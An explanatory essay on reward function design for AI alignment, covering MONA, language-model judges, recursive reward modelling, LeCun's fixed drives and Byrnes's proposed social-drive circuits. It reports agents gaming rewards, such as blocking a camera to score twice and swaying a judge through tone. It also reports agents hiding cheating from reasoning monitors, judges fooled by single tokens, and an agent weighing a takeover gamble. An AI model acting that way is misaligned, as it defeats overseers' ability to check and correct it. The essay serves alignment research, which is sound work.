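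The third task was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent could block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures for neural-network agents from the original team's published data. The agent trained in the ordinary way cheated 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. In *MONA three month later*, the DeepMind team adds that MONA also trained the cheating out of an agent that already cheated.

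Approval in the grid experiment was calculated perfectly, which no human overseer could do. Heath replaced this calculation with two trained classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The best version never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time. It probably hadn't learned much, since it trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat.

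### What MONA gives up

MONA deliberately bases its approval on human prejudgement, which Silver and Sutton would object to. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on results, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan decision and scoring the outcome. The agent then learned to cheat again, using the tone of its summary to sway the frozen copy.

This conflicts with hindsight feedback, which made the simulated shopping assistant honest by waiting until after the purchase to collect feedback. But the two methods address different problems. Hindsight feedback catches a single lie that the user will later discover, while MONA removes the incentive for multi-step schemes. MONA does not address one-step tricks, such as flattery or code that stores the expected test answers.

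The designer therefore has to choose a step that people can judge as a whole. For a health assistant, a step could be one message or one week's plan. A comment under *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* argues that even a fallible rater is harder to fool about a single step than about the result of several weeks' work. That is plausible. But a personal assistant takes too many steps for its user to rate them all, so a trained model would have to supply most of the approval.

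The larger drawback is in long-range planning. A MONA agent can follow a months-long plan only if the overseer can see why each step makes sense. A coach who knows that beginners hate the first month of running could approve a running plan through the bad weeks, but not a plan whose benefit only the agent understood. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way.

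An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. If the approval is an expert's estimate of how well things would go if the expert took over after each step, the agent provably does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next step at every point. Designers can also let the agent look a few steps ahead. On the grid, this made up for noisy approval, but with a long enough horizon the agent went back to blocking the camera. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

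### A language model as judge

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that a reward function is written in code, not natural language, so an agent will learn whatever the code literally rewards, even if the programmers meant something else. An obvious answer is to have the code send a record of the agent's behaviour to a language model, together with written principles, and use the model's verdict as the reward.

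For the health assistant, the principles might be a weighted checklist, usually called a rubric. Suppose "takes the bad knee into account" has a weight of 3, "is honest about the risks" 2 and "leaves time for friends" 1. A plan that meets only the first two criteria scores (3 + 2)/6, or 0.83. A user can add a line to this rubric, and anyone can read it, which is much easier than working out what the millions of parameters in a reward network do.

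The method works well for training chatbots. In constitutional AI, a version Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers according to written principles, and its choices train the reward model. In 2025 researchers at Scale AI trained a model on rubrics for medical questions. The model scored up to roughly 30 percent higher on a health test than one trained on a judge's overall ratings.

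Judges become less reliable when a model is trained extensively to satisfy them. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges often marked an answer correct when it consisted of only a colon or an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". They noticed this when a model in training stopped solving problems and produced only such openings. Training a judge on examples of the trick nearly eliminated these errors, but that required knowing about the trick beforehand.

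OpenAI reported a subtler failure that year. It used a language model to read a programming agent's written reasoning and penalised the agent for planning to cheat. With enough training, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing about it. MONA's experiments also used language-model judges, and under ordinary reinforcement learning neither prevented the cheating. The judge of the programming tests gave high marks to trivial tests, and the monitor of the loan summaries almost never found a mention of nationality. The DeepMind team once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. The team suspects that earlier safety training had made the model avoid the subject.

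These judges failed because they scored only part of what mattered or rewarded a surface pattern. A better rubric or a stronger model can fix such failures, as long as people notice them. In 2025, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without neural reward models because it expected the model to exploit them.

Byrnes replies that human feedback in a chatbot puts "a gentle thumb on the scale", favouring some of the behaviours that pre-training has already supplied. An agent built without human data gets all its behaviour from reward, so it has to optimise the reward much harder. He anticipates the objection that a language model pushed too hard against its reward model merely prints "bean bean bean", which is harmless. Byrnes answers that this happens because the language model's skill comes from pre-training. If the skill comes from reinforcement learning instead, he argues, the same pressure produces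 a capable agent with a strange goal.

The contrast is less sharp now that developers also use reinforcement learning to teach language models new skills, although Byrnes still argued in July 2026 that language models rely mostly on imitation. A language model could serve as the judge for an agent like Silver's planned superlearner, even if the agent had never been trained on text. The reward would draw on an understanding of "fitness" and "that hurt" that the agent lacked, but it would depend on human data.

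### Using AI to help people judge

A judge has to understand the work it evaluates. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, which builds up the ability to evaluate complex work in stages. People first train simple agents with ordinary human feedback. Those agents then help people evaluate a more capable agent's work, and that agent can help evaluate the next one. To train an agent that writes novels, for instance, a person might use one assistant to summarise the plot, another to check it for contradictions and a third to assess the prose. The person still gives the rating, but no longer has to read every draft.

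Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes a similar idea, in which an overseer gets help from assistants, powerful computers and the previous system. Both proposals assume that evaluating work is easier than doing it, and that the helpers' tasks are easier still. OpenAI found some support for this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. Trainers preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's in 63 percent of cases with naturally occurring bugs, though it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist.

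Byrnes has three objections. He knows of no way to make the first helper trustworthy if it is an experience-driven agent, even a weak one. A trustworthy helper might also change as it learns the new ideas it needs to follow a stronger agent's work. Finally, a helper that checks one decision in a thousand lacks the knowledge behind that decision. An agent that has spent six months planning a company bases each decision on everything it has learned about the business, so the helper would have to redo most of the project to check one.

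The last objection is a good one for an agent that keeps learning, and it also applies to MONA's overseer. It is weaker if the helper follows the project from the start or the agent has to keep notes that explain its decisions. The second objection is more speculative. Byrnes's own account has separate processes for learning facts and desires, which implies that learning a new idea doesn't necessarily change what a system aims at.

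A commenter suggested making the judge as intelligent as the agent. Byrnes replied that the judge could follow the agent's long-term planning only if it could plan at the same level, and that it would also need good aims. To build such a judge, he argued, developers would already have to know how to build a safe agent.

### Drives that nobody can change

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, would write the most important part of the reward once and then fix it. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes an agent that minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

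cost = intrinsic cost + critic's estimate

The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, and neither learning nor anyone outside can change it. The critic is a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost, much as a value function predicts future reward. The agent uses its world model to predict the outcomes of several courses of action and picks the one with the lowest total cost. Suppose a household robot can either cross a crowded kitchen or go around it. Crossing has an intrinsic cost of 0.2 now, and the critic predicts a future cost of 3 from collisions, for a total of 3.2. Going around has an intrinsic cost of 0.5 now and a predicted future cost of 1, for a total of 1.5, so the robot goes around.

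LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to drives such as pain and hunger. Designers could add other drives, such as one that lowers the cost when the agent sees joy in people nearby, which he hopes would produce empathy. A separate module adjusts the weight of each drive to suit the task.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds world models and announced about $1 billion in funding in March 2026. The approach has worked best so far on perception and planning. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a world model from June 2025, was trained on over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. Its cost function measured the difference between the predicted scene and a picture of the goal, so the experiment was a good test of the planner but did not test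 hard-wired empathy.

Byrnes criticised LeCun's proposal in 2023, mainly because LeCun names the drives he wants without explaining what code would produce them. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* presents Silver and Sutton's essay as a second case of the same mistake. In LeCun's design, the critic module could also come to value things that the intrinsic cost doesn't favour, which is a form of goal misgeneralisation.

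Rewarding a robot for joy in people nearby illustrates the problem. A program that detects smiles would reward the robot for drugging people or surrounding itself with photographs of smiling people, and it would give no reward for sparing someone in the next room. Making the code unchangeable would stop the agent from rewriting it, but the agent could still fake what the code measures. Users also couldn't change a fixed drive by complaining, so the design would lose the main advantage of the two-level scheme.

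### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes also wants fixed drives, but he wants some of them to respond to what the agent is thinking, so that they can penalize even lies that nobody catches. People often feel bad about a lie nobody will discover, and he thinks the brain's reward function causes this.

In his account, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses, the brain has two interacting parts. One starts almost blank and learns from experience. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards that shape that learning.

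*Reward Function Design* illustrates the key idea with fear of spiders. Genes can build a crude detector that makes it unpleasant to see a big spider. They can't build a detector for having good reason to think that one is behind the sofa, because that thought looks different in every brain. If the value function alone generalised from seeing a spider to thinking one is hidden, the fear would fade. Suppose the thought of a hidden spider starts with a value of −0.8 because it resembles seeing one. Each time the person has the thought and sees no spider, the reward is 0. With a step size α of 0.1, the value shrinks to −0.28 after ten such occasions.

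Byrnes proposes that the brain generalises before it calculates the reward. A small predictor learns from the crude detector which thoughts tend to go with spiders, and its output feeds into the reward. The thought of a hidden spider then produces a real penalty each time, so the value function continues to give that thought a low value.

He suggests a similar circuit for caring about people:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, which tell the brain that a person is present.
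2. While a person is present, a predictor learns which patterns of thought go with people and their feelings.
3. When nobody is present, the predictor stops learning but keeps reading the brain's thoughts.
4. If it recognises the thought of someone suffering, it triggers a penalty, even if that person is far away.

The third step matters most because, if the predictor kept learning while people were away, it would learn that hurting an absent friend has no unpleasant effects. Byrnes illustrates the step's effect with an all-powerful being who offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse in return for destroying a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he would refuse because the thought itself is unpleasant.

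A health assistant with such a circuit would get a penalty for planning to deceive its user, whether or not the user could find out. Its designers would need a way to read the relevant thoughts from its world model. They would also need to keep the reading accurate as the model changed, which is difficult if the predictor learns only in certain situations. Training could also teach the assistant to represent its plans in a form the predictor couldn't detect, much as OpenAI's programming agent learned to cheat without writing about it.

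### Sympathy and pride

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) applies these ideas and proposes giving an agent two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that someone you admire approves of you and unpleasant to think that they disapprove. Byrnes would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights.

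A very capable agent with only sympathy might strap everyone to a table and keep them on heroin. Byrnes hopes that the wish for approval would counter this by making the agent proud to be honest, helpful and respectful of what people want.

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026) explains why wanting people's approval might not lead an agent to manipulate them. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it now, and that feels bad. The imagined Hugh judges the plan before Alex carries it out, so a plan to fool the real Hugh gets a low score. This resembles Everitt's remedy of scoring plans with the current reward function, except that an imagined person replaces the function.

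Byrnes uses a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist to consider whether this would survive a large difference in power. The pessimist points out that he pictures getting caught when he is tempted to lie, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to picture that. The optimist replies that people also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, who will never catch them. The pessimist answers that people tend to start behaving badly when they have unchecked power or no company.

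Byrnes also worries that an agent might care about too few beings or too many, for example by spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears instead of people. Another worry is that, over time, the agent's wish to bring about certain outcomes might crowd out its wish to behave well.

One commenter suggested that an AI might take pride in the approval of other copies of itself and ignore people. Another asked what would correct the imagined approver if its approval drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that the March post contained no plan for making AI safe and that he didn't have one. The July post goes further, but he says its ideas need a lot of scrutiny.

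It is fairly safe to say that some people act decently when nobody is watching, and that their brains have some way of producing this behavior. The proposed circuit is a hypothesis, and Byrnes wants to test it against detailed maps of the brain's wiring. An artificial version might produce kindness in an agent with no body, childhood or equals, but this is a guess built on that hypothesis. Byrnes thinks the innate part would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody has written them.

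*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether designers need to copy human motives at all. It argues that an agent's motives, taken together, only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the agent actually meets. This is a weaker requirement, but the post concedes that an agent with long-term goals may find a harmful plan that its other motives happen not to rule out.

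### A field of reward function design

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, December 2025) calls for more people to work on these questions. A reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code but has an enormous effect. If AlphaZero got a point for losing instead of winning, it would become superhuman at losing. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He finds the same gap in the neuroscience that AI researchers draw on, which mostly studies how the brain learns from rewards and neglects where they come from. He calls the proposals by LeCun and by Silver and Sutton "fundamentally doomed", but credits the three researchers for having proposals at all.

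The gap is real, though Byrnes overstates it a little. Singh, Knox, Booth and others have studied for years how reward functions succeed and fail. Their experiments usually began with a known score or a task that everyone understood, whereas Byrnes wants a reward that makes an agent care about people.

Some commenters disputed his comparison between a person, who can learn to drive in about a week, and self-driving cars, which took 15 years and billions of dollars. Learner drivers have grown up around traffic, and they use roads that people redesigned for human drivers over a century. These advantages weaken his case that language models are missing something basic, but hardly affect the case for studying rewards. Another commenter thought language-model developers needed the same field, since they mostly examine how a few existing training methods work instead of trying different rewards.

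A commenter on *Reward Function Design* believes the answer is already known and that designers should make agents risk-averse. The agent's utility would be 1 − e^(−aw), where w is how much it has of whatever it values and a sets how cautious it is. If a is 1, a guaranteed 2 units has a utility of 0.86, while a 60 percent chance of a million units has an expected utility of only 0.6. Such an agent would rather earn modest resources through honest work than gamble on taking over, whatever it wanted the resources for.

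The arithmetic is right, but it describes an agent that already has these preferences. Replying to other mathematical proposals in the same thread, Byrnes distinguishes describing the motives an agent should have from writing a reward function that produces them. The formula also stops protecting people once the agent is nearly certain that a takeover would succeed. If the chance of success is 99 percent, the gamble is worth 0.99, and the developers would have to offer more than 4.6 to match it.
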